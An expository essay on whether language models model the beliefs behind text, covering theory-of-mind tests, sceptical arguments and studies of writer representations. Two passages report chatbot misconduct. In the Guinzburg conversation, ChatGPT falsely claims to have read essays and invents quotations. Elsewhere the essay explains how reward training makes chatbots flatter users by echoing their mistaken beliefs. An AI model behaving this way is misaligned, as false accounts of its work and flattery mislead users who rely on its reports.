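# Whether language models model the human thinking behind text, and what theory-of-mind tests show

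## Language models, other minds and the three questions at issue

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what people do by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. Since chatbots began to give sensible answers about what characters in a story think, researchers have disagreed about what those answers show. Critics hold that a model produces the words that normally express thinking without any grasp of the thinking. Others reply that a network could hardly predict human text so well unless it modelled, to some degree, the people who write it. Both sides base their arguments on how developers build these systems.

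### From predicting text to answering questions

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. The cuts can fall in odd places. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of values that roughly encodes what the token might mean. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which mix in information from the rest of the text. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both animals and sport, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came up earlier. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

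One run of the network, from the input to the probabilities for the next token, is called a forward pass. The patterns of activity in the network's layers during a forward pass are the model's internal states. To write a reply, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result, so a 300-token reply takes 300 forward passes.

Developers start training with a network whose billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, have random values. They feed it text, and at each position they compare its probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The penalty for each prediction is

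loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose a training text contains the words "Sally will look for her marble in the", followed by "basket". If the network gave "basket" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7 (using natural logarithms). If it gave a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. An algorithm then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection of text. Nobody labels the text or marks the passages about beliefs. Anything that lowers the penalty can end up in the parameters, including spelling, facts, the stock phrases of detective novels, and possibly something about how beliefs guide what people do, and the formula alone does not determine which of these the network learns.

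Most companies keep the details of their training private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Next-token training began with up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then by a final batch of long documents. This produced a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

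Chat training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of requests with good replies. Then they show it pairs of replies, one better than the other, and adjust the parameters to make the better kind more probable. In many systems, human raters judge which reply is better. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task and the developers reward the successful ones. Training the larger Olmo model, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days, with about 47 spent on the base model and 9 on the later stages.

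The short final phase of training matters for the dispute because a base model's output approximates what some writer would have put next, whereas a chat model's output also leans towards what raters and automatic checkers approved. When a chatbot writes "I think", it does so partly because developers trained it to write as an assistant, so the phrase is weak evidence of anything inside the network. The training text is also no longer all written by humans. Ettinger and colleagues mixed worked-out reasoning into the later part of base training and used synthetic examples of such reasoning in chat training.

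A reasoning trace is text that a model writes to work through a problem before it gives its answer. Olmo 3 has a "Think" version that writes a trace and an "Instruct" version that skips it for speed. Traces help because each forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much calculation can go into a single token. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, later passes can use it, much as a person uses scratch paper. Keller and Eisenmann report that traces improve performance on tasks that involve logic and relations. A trace also reads like someone thinking aloud, but rewarding a model for a correct final answer does not ensure that the written steps are the ones that led to it.

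A commercial chatbot adds ordinary software around the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. It assembles the prompt, calls outside tools and tracks the state of a task. If a chatbot remembers a user's name from last week, the harness may be responsible.

### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne story

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They defined it as attributing mental states to oneself and to others. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour. People make such inferences all day. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and supposes that she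 wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there.

Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a man in a cage who could not get at some bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and was correct on 21 of 24 trials. The study is useful here because Premack and Woodruff found several explanations for her success. Sarah might have completed a familiar sequence by association. She might have attributed to the man a wish for the bananas and knowledge of how to get them. Or she might have put herself in his place and picked what she would do. To test this last idea, they varied the actor. Sarah chose the picture with the good outcome eight times out of eight for her favourite trainer, but only twice out of eight for a man she showed no affection for. This counts against the idea that she was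 only picking what she would do herself. Association was harder to exclude, and Premack and Woodruff conceded that the original experiment could not decide the matter.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others saw a more general problem, which *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains with a piece of chocolate. If the chocolate is in the basket and a hungry person is looking for food, an observer who knows where the chocolate is can expect the person to try the basket, without attributing any belief to them. As long as people's beliefs are true, predictions from their beliefs match predictions from the facts. A test of whether the observer attributes beliefs therefore needs a case where the two predictions differ, such as one where the person has a false belief.

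Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test for children in 1983. The best-known version is a simpler one. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith acted it out with dolls in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985). Sally puts her marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

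The right answer is the basket. Sally did not see Anne move the marble, and nobody has told her about it, so she will look for it where she left it. A child who answers from the marble's real location will name the box. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, so that a child who has not followed the story is not counted as having trouble with beliefs.

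According to the OECS, young children consistently name the place where the object really is, and later, typically in the preschool years, they come to answer correctly just as consistently. Researchers have found this change around the world, though its timing varies.

Bloom and German nevertheless warned against treating the task as a test for theory of mind as a whole. A child must also follow two characters, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds fail a similar task about a photograph instead of a belief, in which someone photographs a scene and then changes it, and the child has to say what the picture shows. Children too young to pass do take account of what others know. Two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf named it and gestured towards it more often when their parent had not seen it put there.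 Failing the task therefore shows little by itself, but Bloom and German thought that passing it was informative, and wrote that a chimpanzee's success would be "big news".

It is less clear that passing a test shows the tested ability when the subject is a machine. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, use the mirror test as a comparison. In that test, an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a mark on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot. The robot would pass, but we would learn nothing about self-recognition in robots or in children. Language models raise a similar worry because they have solved many false-belief stories but made mistakes when the stories were changed slightly.

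### Three questions about thinking and text

The criticism that a chatbot doesn't understand human thinking can mean several things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

It can concern the writer of a text. Suppose a hotel review begins: "The manager was kind enough to explain, twice, that we were imagining the noise." To predict the next sentence, it helps to infer that the guest was annoyed rather than grateful, though the review never mentions annoyance. The annoyance is part of the unwritten thinking that led the guest to choose those words, which can be called the latent thought behind the text. One question is whether a model infers anything like this when it predicts what comes next.

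It can also concern the people a text describes. Suppose an office worker tells a chatbot that Dana moved the two o'clock meeting from room 4 to room 9 after Luis had gone to lunch, that nobody has told Luis, and that she needs to catch him just before it starts. The chatbot should send her to room 4, where Luis will expect the meeting to be. To reach that answer by reasoning, the model has to track what Luis believes, as a child has to track what Sally believes. This differs from inferring the writer's thoughts, since the office worker knows where the meeting is. Similarly, the narrator of the Sally-Anne story knows that the marble is in the box, while Sally thinks it is in the basket. A model might track a narrator's view well and a character's badly, or the reverse.

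Finally, the charge can concern the model's account of itself. Suppose a user asks a chatbot why it answered "basket", and it replies that Sally did not see Anne move the marble. This is a good reason, but textbook discussions of the story give the same one, so the model could have reproduced it from them regardless of what led to its answer. Even a perfect score on stories about Sally would not show whether the stated reason matches the internal states of the network that produced "basket".

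### What a "yes" could mean

A yes answer to any of these questions can be a weak or a strong claim. The weakest is that a model predicts behaviour, meaning that its output matches what people go on to do or say. A stronger claim is that the model represents mental states. On this view, something inside the network stands for "Sally believes the marble is in the basket", separately from whatever stands for the marble's real position, and the model's answer depends on that representation. An even stronger claim is that the model works out Sally's belief by the same process as a human.

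In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne puts her fork in the kitchen and leaves, and Sally moves it to the bedroom. Where will Anne look for it? A system that has learned only that forks are usually in kitchens will correctly answer "the kitchen", without representing Anne's belief or doing anything that resembles human reasoning about her. If Anne instead leaves the fork in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen, the same system gives the wrong answer.

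*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes a related distinction between associative theory of mind, a mapping from cues about mental states to behaviour, and causal theory of mind, an understanding of mental states as causes of behaviour. Someone with causal theory of mind understands that Sally's belief sends her to the basket, so they can also work out that letting her see where the marble went would send her to the box.

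Hu and colleagues use symbols to distinguish matching people's answers from matching their thinking. A person observes an action A and infers a mental state M by a mental computation f. A model receives the same A and outputs M′ by a computation f′. One can ask whether M′ equals M, or whether f′ equals f. In their view, much of the disagreement about theory of mind in language models comes from confusing these two questions. Favourable studies mostly show that the outputs match, while unfavourable ones mostly use altered stories as evidence that the computations differ, and both can be correct. Hu and colleagues think research should concentrate on the computations. Whether a model represents beliefs is a question that falls between these two, since a network could keep a separate record of Sally's belief and still compute it in a way that no human does.

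It is hard to show that the process is the same in models and people, because psychologists do not agree on what f is in people. People may hold something like a theory of how mental states cause actions and use it to infer the mental state behind an action. They may instead simulate the other person with their own decision-making, or go more directly from visible features to a mental state. Premack and Woodruff accepted that people's expectations rest on association in highly familiar situations. A model that relies on association in a familiar story is therefore not obviously doing anything different from people, and unfamiliar stories are a better test of whether the two differ.

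Engineers can inspect every number in a network whose parameters are available, but this does not tell them what f′ is. Keller and Eisenmann point out that training sets billions of parameters automatically, and that a complete description of the hardware and the arithmetic does not show what procedure the network carries out. To show that a network represents Sally's belief, researchers have to find an internal state that seems to stand for it, deliberately change that state, and check whether the answer changes from the basket to the box.

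## The argument that no thought lies behind a chatbot's text

Sceptics who hold that no thinking lies behind a chatbot's text may mean that the model has no thoughts of its own to express. They may also mean that it cannot represent the thoughts of the people who wrote its training text, or of the people they wrote about. A model could lack thoughts of its own and still represent other people's, just as a spreadsheet of survey answers can record what a thousand voters believe without having any beliefs itself. The best-known sceptical arguments differ in which of these claims they support, and some apply only to models trained only on text.

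### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning. By form they mean anything observable, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, such as informing someone of a fact or asking for help. M contains the pair (e, i) if people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an utterance means getting from e to i. A listener does this by combining the conventional meaning of the words with knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. If someone mentions that a photographer asked them to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that the photographer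 wanted them to put a hand inside their coat flap.

Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only to predict text receives expressions but never the intents behind them, and that expressions alone do not carry enough information to recover how the two are paired. They conclude that no such model can learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will answer. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. As long as A only wants to chat about her day, O may pass for B. Then she sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks of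 it. O does not know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do with similar messages. Later, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. O has nothing useful to offer. When Bender and Koller put a similar request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The story implies that replies will break down when the situation is new and the answer depends on the physical world. GPT-2 fitted this prediction, but later models do not. Rothschild (2024) writes in *Language and Thought* that models do a reasonable job of answering questions about what follows from a described situation, across a wide range of subjects. For example, he asked ChatGPT what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. Bender and Koller had not expected more text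 to help. They argued that people keep forming new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But Rothschild points out that there is not enough training text in the world for models to answer by copying it. O had also overheard only two people, whereas a chatbot's training text includes many accounts of bears, sticks and ropes.

The claim that meaning is unlearnable in principle depends on the premise that form lacks the necessary information about intents, not on how well models behave. Bender and Koller make some concessions on this premise. They accept that whatever O learned reflects A's and B's intents. They also imagine a model trained only on Java programs and argue that it could never learn what the programs do. Some colleagues objected that public Java code includes unit tests, which specify what output a piece of code should give for a given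 input. Bender and Koller granted that a system could learn something of Java's meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

Ordinary text also contains something like unit tests. A novelist explains that a character meant her compliment to hurt, or a forum user adds that he was being sarcastic. The main question is whether a network can discover for itself that such passages help explain what other passages mean. The thought experiment cannot settle this, because its inventors decide what the octopus can learn.

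O's trouble with coconuts is also weak evidence about whether it can grasp what a speaker thinks or feels. An octopus that has never seen a coconut could not pick one out on a beach, but it might still register that A is proud of her catapult. "Cool idea, great job!" is a fitting reply to someone who feels proud.

### No intent and no model of the reader

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that a language model produces text without communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. The reason it gives is that "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener", and that the machine has no ability to do so. People who communicate, by contrast, have something they want to get across, keep track of each other's mental states and rely on knowledge that both sides know they share. Even with a stranger's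 text, a reader builds a partial model of the writer. The paper therefore calls the meaning people find in a model's text an illusion, which arises because they read any fluent text in their own language as if someone meant something by it. It calls such a model a stochastic parrot, a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to probabilities, without reference to meaning.

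Their reason can be read in two ways. People wrote much of the training data to share thoughts with readers, so in one sense the data are full of examples of sharing thoughts. But in next-token training, the model itself never addresses someone and finds out how they took it. That is a good reason to doubt that the model has intents of its own, but it does little to show that the model doesn't represent the world or its readers. Someone who only eavesdrops can still learn a great deal about what other people know and want. Similarly, a network might have no intent to inform anyone and still contain an internal state that distinguishes text for children from text for specialists.

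The parrot label also covers several claims, and *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* faults critics for tending to switch to another claim after losing the argument over one. The claim it calls Markovian is that statistical transitions between symbols fully describe what a model does. That was accurate for older n-gram models, which predicted each word from the few words before it. It is true of a modern network only if the network has no meaningful internal states or learned representations. Researchers can check for these by looking inside the network, but they cannot infer their absence from the fact that the network outputs probabilities.

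An essay in Startwords accepts that language models do not yet represent their own communicative goals or the other person's state of mind, but argues that there is more to meaning than these.

### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić (2026) develop this reply in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They start from three statements that cannot all be true: chatbot text is meaningful, text is meaningful only if whatever produced it had communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Bender and her colleagues deny that the text is meaningful. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever credit ChatGPT with beliefs, desires and intentions. Stone and Stojnić think that chatbots probably lack intentions but that their text is meaningful anyway, because meaning does not require intentions even in humans.

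According to Stone and Stojnić, words get their meaning from shared conventions and from a history that connects each use to earlier ones, and a chatbot's words can have both. In one of their examples, Dr. X looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He is thinking of Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch has stopped. The nurse gives Jane the medication at the wrong time and can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. Dr. X's words meant something he did not have in mind. Similarly, a speaker who means to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" has used the word "bat" without intending to.

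One argument for doubting that chatbots have intentions concerns how they are trained. Developers tune a chatbot to score well with a reward model, a program that estimates how human raters would judge a reply. The reward model scores text, and nothing ensures that it consistently gives higher scores to text that conveys a particular proposition. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds, "I think it's P." A flattering chatbot might start with "Yes" in either case, answering "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, because replies with "yes" score well. The reward model also reflects the raters' average preferences and has no access to what the current user believes. A person who intends to inform someone, by contrast, is committed to producing a particular change in that person's mind.

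Text can also get its meaning from someone else's intentions. In a set of lecture slides, Bender (2024) gives the example of a "No parking" sign, which has no intent of its own but stands in for the people who put it there. Stone and Stojnić accept this kind of explanation for a bank's form letters and for automatic displays at railway stations. They do not think it works for chatbots, because no designer decides what a particular reply should convey.

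Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation with ChatGPT that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. Guinzburg asked it to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It praised an essay as "stunning" without retrieving the text. When she grew suspicious, it assured her that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić argue that anyone who calls these statements false must accept that the sentences have their ordinary meaning. The conversation also shows why meaningful text is weak evidence of thought, because the sentences described a careful reader with a sense of style even though nothing in the system had read the essays.

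This reply refutes the idea that readers only imagine the meaning of a chatbot's sentences, but it does not resolve the doubt about the model's own intentions. On the separate question of whether the model can represent what other people think, Stone and Stojnić note only that there is substantial controversy.

### Text as testimony

Someone who accepts that a chatbot's sentences have meaning may still feel cheated on learning that a chatbot wrote them. The pseudonymous online writer TsviBT defends this reaction in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), arguing that when people share words, they care mainly about the thinking that produced them, and that as of 2025 there is no such thinking behind a language model's text. TsviBT concludes that this text cannot serve the same role in communication as human text, and that people should not share it as though someone had written it.

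To support the claim about what readers care about, TsviBT describes what an assertion involves. A person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it, can answer follow-up questions and may change their mind later. Others can also trace the claim to its source. If Bob and Carol both speak badly of Alice but are both relying on Eve, a listener needs to know that there is only one witness. Someone reading a model's text has no witness to question.

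One commenter replied that this depends on the text. A 2,000-digit number that disproved the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers, would be just as valuable if it came from a model, because anyone could check it, but a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses would lose all its value if a model had made them up. So TsviBT's premise is most convincing for text that readers can't check for themselves.

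Commenters objected more to the claim that no thinking lies behind the text. One thought that simply interacting with language models contradicts it. In reply, TsviBT saw no strong reason to deny that models have the mental states needed for grammar, or for facts such as Baghdad being the capital of Iraq, and called these states proximal. On this view, models lack distal states, the deeper processes that generate concepts and that original science especially needs. Another commenter objected to the essay's statement that no mind behind the text carries out investigations, and pointed to a task in which GPT-5 had written code and corrected itself. TsviBT answered that the statement referred to investigations that lead to new and interesting concepts.

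These answers narrow the claim considerably, to whether the models of 2025 could do original research. A model that did such research would count against it. The narrower claim is irrelevant to whether a model can work out which room Luis will go to for his meeting.

TsviBT's practical advice depends on who is responsible for the words, so someone can accept it without taking a view on the disputed premise that no thought lies behind a chatbot's text. One commenter observed that even if language models had minds, their text would still not be the testimony of the person who posted it. Another compared the models to a human ghostwriter, who certainly has thoughts.

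### What the brain evidence shows

A different sceptical argument comes from neuroscience. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews brain scans and studies of people with brain damage. The scans show a set of connected areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond when people hear, read or see signed language, and when they produce language themselves. These areas respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and more to real words than to invented ones. But they respond little when people do arithmetic, solve unfamiliar problems or think about what someone else believes. Other networks handle those tasks, including one researchers call the theory of mind network.

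Brain damage that destroys much of the language network can cause aphasia, a difficulty with words and grammar. Some people with severe aphasia can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and understand what another person believes. In an example from The New York Times (2024), they see 123 followed by 321 and recognise that 456 should be followed by 654. Researchers tested participants' language carefully to make sure that the damage affected words and grammar, not only speech. There is strong evidence that adults can think without the language network. Fedorenko and colleagues are more cautious about whether language helps children to develop certain kinds of thinking. Some linguists reject their overall view. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, holds that language creates thoughts, though he argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory.

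In a 2025 essay in The Verge, Benjamin Riley, founder of Cognitive Resonance, applies these findings to chatbots. He argues that chatbots are fundamentally models of language and that human thinking is "largely independent of human language" (quoted in Futurism). He concludes that chatbots only emulate the communicative function of language and do not think or reason.

The word "language" changes meaning between these premises. For Fedorenko and colleagues, it means the machinery in the brain that handles words and grammar. A chatbot learns from text, which people used all of their mental abilities to produce. When someone writes "Luis will go to room 4, because nobody has told him", the language network supplies the words, but the writer also had to work out what Luis believes. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley on Substack, makes this point by distinguishing neural from informational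 separability. Two processes can run in different parts of the brain while the output of one carries information about the other. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves write that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought, which implies that the two are correlated.

This answers Riley's argument, but it does not show that any model has recovered the thinking from the text. His conclusion depends both on the finding that people can reason about beliefs without language and on the further claim that nothing could learn to do so *from* language. Evidence from brain scans and aphasia does not address that further claim. Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that intact language is not sufficient for thought, which is more directly relevant to chatbots and is a good reason not to treat fluent text as proof of reasoning.

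Riley adds that people have a lot of tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which is hard to put into words. This limits what a model can learn from text, but it matters less for beliefs about where someone left a marble, which are easy to describe.

Rothschild takes the development of AI as evidence that language is useful for thought. By his account, the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on natural language. He attributes this to compression. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, not much more than thirty seconds of a very low-quality video call. A verbal description keeps the facts people care about and drops most other detail, which makes it feasible to work out what follows from them. Even if he is right about machines, human brains may work differently, and Rothschild leaves open how far language shapes human thought.

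### "It's just predicting the next token"

One objection is that a language model only predicts the next token, so it cannot do anything as complex as thinking. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that the same reasoning would make humans "just next-child producers", since evolution selected them for reproductive success. Humans can still think, so it is a mistake to assume that a simple training objective must produce a simple system.

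They admit that the comparison is imperfect. Our ancestors' environment was probably richer than a collection of online text, and competition for resources may have favoured thinking in a way that predicting text does not. But humans with motives wrote most of that text, and a model that captured those motives might predict it better. A separate argument for the opposite view is based on this possibility.

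Hussain and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that "it's just a machine." If cognition is defined as a human capacity, the conclusion that machines lack it follows from the definition alone. Researchers once applied the terms "emotion" and "self-awareness" only to humans, then found it useful to extend them to animals. People do attribute too much to machines that talk, as users of the simple 1960s chatbot ELIZA did, and Hussain and colleagues accept this as a reason for caution.

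They do not argue that language models think, and they exempt Bender and Koller from their criticism because those two specify, in their octopus argument, what the model is supposed to lack. "It's just prediction" becomes a serious argument only when someone also says which ability prediction cannot produce, and why.

### Models that learn from more than text

The "just prediction" objection is also inaccurate for current chatbots, which go through reinforcement learning after next-token training. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that next-token training still uses the vast majority of data and computing power.

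Bender and Koller's argument in its original form does not cover these chatbots. They defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they allowed that other kinds of training could teach some aspects of meaning, such as training on dialogue annotated for whether the communication succeeded. A rater's judgement of a reply is a crude signal of this sort. Rewarding a model for programs that pass their tests also gives it the connection between code and result that was missing in the Java example. A defender of the octopus argument can answer that raters' approval contains very little information about what anyone meant. That may be true, but the dispute is then about how much a model has learned, not about what is impossible in principle.

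Chat training also weakens the parrot argument, because the model does in a sense address someone, and its parameters change according to how its reply is received. Stone and Stojnić still see no communicative intention in this. They think additions such as reasoning traces only make intentions harder to attribute, because they obscure the basis of the system's choices, and that the same reward model still guides the output. Their description fits less well where the reward depends on a correct result rather than a rater's taste, though being right is still a different goal from getting a particular reader to believe something. None of this affects TsviBT's point about accountability, since no training method makes a model answerable for its words.

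Training on human approval may even encourage a model to represent what people think without giving it anything to say. Stone and Stojnić cite research finding that many chatbots repeat users' mistaken preconceptions and give warmer feedback on work that the user cares about. To flatter people this way, a network has to pick up on what they believe or hope to hear, even if it has no intention to inform them. It may rely on shallow cues, such as the words "I think it's P", or it may keep some record of the user's beliefs, and the flattery alone is not enough to tell which.

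## Predicting text as inference about its writer

If knowing a writer's thoughts makes the next word easier to predict, next-token training should favour networks that can infer those thoughts. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in response to the suggestion that a model trained to imitate people could match them but not surpass them.

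Sutskever said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". That reality includes people, who behave as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas. He held that a model could deduce these from next-token prediction and then estimate, up to a point, what someone far wiser than any real person would do.

This is a convincing account of what training rewards. Writers' thoughts affect their words, so a network that picks up on the thoughts can predict the words better. But learning spelling and stock phrases also lowers the training penalty, and Sutskever did not specify how good the predictions must be before they require more than these. Training also gives a network no reason to recover thoughts that left no mark on the text. For example, a model can predict a restaurant critic's review just as well without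 knowing that she was worrying about her rent while she described the soup.

### How a guess about the writer changes the next word

A formula makes the argument more precise. Suppose the writer could be in any of several states of mind, s. Then

p(token | context) = Σₛ p(token | s, context) × p(s | context)

The predicted probability of a token is a sum over the writer's possible states. Each term is the probability that a writer in that state would produce the token, multiplied by the probability that the writer is in that state, given the text so far.

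Suppose a diner's review describes raw fish and an hour's wait, and then continues "All in all, a". The next word may be "wonderful" if the diner is being ironic. Let an ironic writer choose that word with probability 0.5 and a sincere one with probability 0.01, and let the chance of irony be 0.2 so far. The model should then give "wonderful" a probability of

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108

Now suppose the review also contains the sentence "The waiter had thoughtfully let our soup cool for us", and that an ironic writer is 36 times as likely to write this as a sincere one. The odds of irony rise from 1 to 4 to 36 to 4, which is a probability of 0.9. The prediction becomes

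0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.451

With logarithms to base 2, the training penalty is in bits, and each one-bit reduction means that the model gave the right word twice the probability. If the diner writes "wonderful", detecting the irony lowers the penalty from about 3.2 bits to 1.1. If the diner writes something else, detecting the irony raises the penalty by about 0.7 bits. Averaged over both outcomes, it still lowers the penalty by about half a bit.

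The formula holds however one divides writers into states, so it does not show that a network carries out this calculation. A network might learn directly that "thoughtfully" in a complaint makes "wonderful" more likely, and arrive at 0.451 without representing irony. Representing irony would still be useful, because an ironic diner is also more likely to write "can't wait to go back". A network that infers the irony once can use it to predict many later words, instead of learning a rule for every pair of phrases.

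### Language models as models of writers

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, turned the idea into two testable claims. The first is that models, when predicting text, sometimes form partial and approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of the people the text mentions. The second is that these representations affect what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what they write. Andreas does not claim that the models are humanlike in general.

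In his account, a writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and puts it into words. The training data contain only the words. To show that a network can still recover some of the rest, Andreas made up an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article contained ten statements by one author, whose type was not labeled. He trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles.

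When the network wrote articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. Critics had argued that models lack communicative intent partly because web text is incoherent. This experiment suggests that a network can learn to distinguish authors even when their collected texts are incoherent as a whole. But these authors differed only in which list of statements they drew on, which is far simpler than any difference between two people.

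For real text, Andreas reviewed work by several groups, including an experiment that Sutskever ran with Alec Radford and Rafal Jozefowicz in 2017. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews and found that a single unit in it tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The unit predicted whether the reviewer's rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, though the training data included no ratings. When they held the unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews accordingly. This is good evidence for both of Andreas's claims, but a review's attitude is a coarse feature that usually shows in its words.

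Another experiment used text adventures and simple laboratory instructions. The models' internal states encoded facts such as whether a beaker was empty, with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied them. After the researchers edited the internal state to represent a beaker as empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out. Andreas treats these states as beliefs. In laboratory instructions, however, the writer's beliefs about the beaker match its actual state, so the experiment cannot show which one the network represents. Psychologists designed the false-belief task to avoid the same problem.

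Andreas's evidence on desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither altered prompt included facts relevant to the questions. The answers therefore depended partly on what sort of person seemed to be giving them, though the experiment measured only the output, not what changed inside the network.

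Andreas describes the representations in these experiments as "narrow slices useful for specific tasks", and all the evidence comes from English. He also gives an example in which a GPT-3 model fails to write like someone with coherent memories. The narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, yet remembered her always making it for them as a child. Andreas thinks such errors may arise because the training data has no labels for the writer's state. Systems built to learn grammar from unlabelled text had the same difficulty and often learned the wrong structure. A few dozen labelled examples improved them considerably, so he suggests labelling some documents with their writers' beliefs and goals.

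### Training on reconstructed thoughts

If writers leave most of their thinking out of a text, developers could try to put it back before they train a model. This is the approach of Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. They treat a passage X as the product of an unwritten, or latent, thought Z:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z)

Here p(Z) is the probability of the thought, and p(X | Z) is the probability that the thought leads to this passage. To predict how a text continues, the model averages over possible thoughts, as in the irony example, but Z is now ordinary prose instead of a label such as "ironic". For example, on a web page that tells readers to centre their data before a statistical analysis, the inserted thought explains why uncentred data would mislead them.

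Nobody has a record of what millions of web authors were thinking, so a model has to make up the thoughts. In Ruan and colleagues' method, GPT-4o-mini first writes thoughts for a starter set of documents. An algorithm called BoLT (Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts) then lets a smaller model produce its own:

1. Train the model on the starter set. At random, put each thought either before its passage, which teaches the model to write from a thought, or after it, which teaches the model to infer a thought from a passage.
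2. Split new documents into short passages, and have the model infer several candidate thoughts for each one, normally four.
3. Give each candidate the weight p(Z, X) / q(Z | X), where q is the probability with which the model proposes that thought after reading the passage. A thought gets a high weight if it is plausible in itself and makes the passage likely. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the model proposes some thoughts more readily than others.
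4. Choose one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and add it to the text.
5. Train the model on the expanded text, then repeat from step 2 with the improved model.

Suppose the passage is "The soup was cold. Wonderful." and the candidates are that the diner is annoyed and that the diner loves cold soup. Their prior probabilities are 0.02 and 0.001, each gives the passage a probability of 0.01, and the model proposes them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. The weights are then 0.0005 and 0.0001, so the algorithm chooses annoyance five times out of six.

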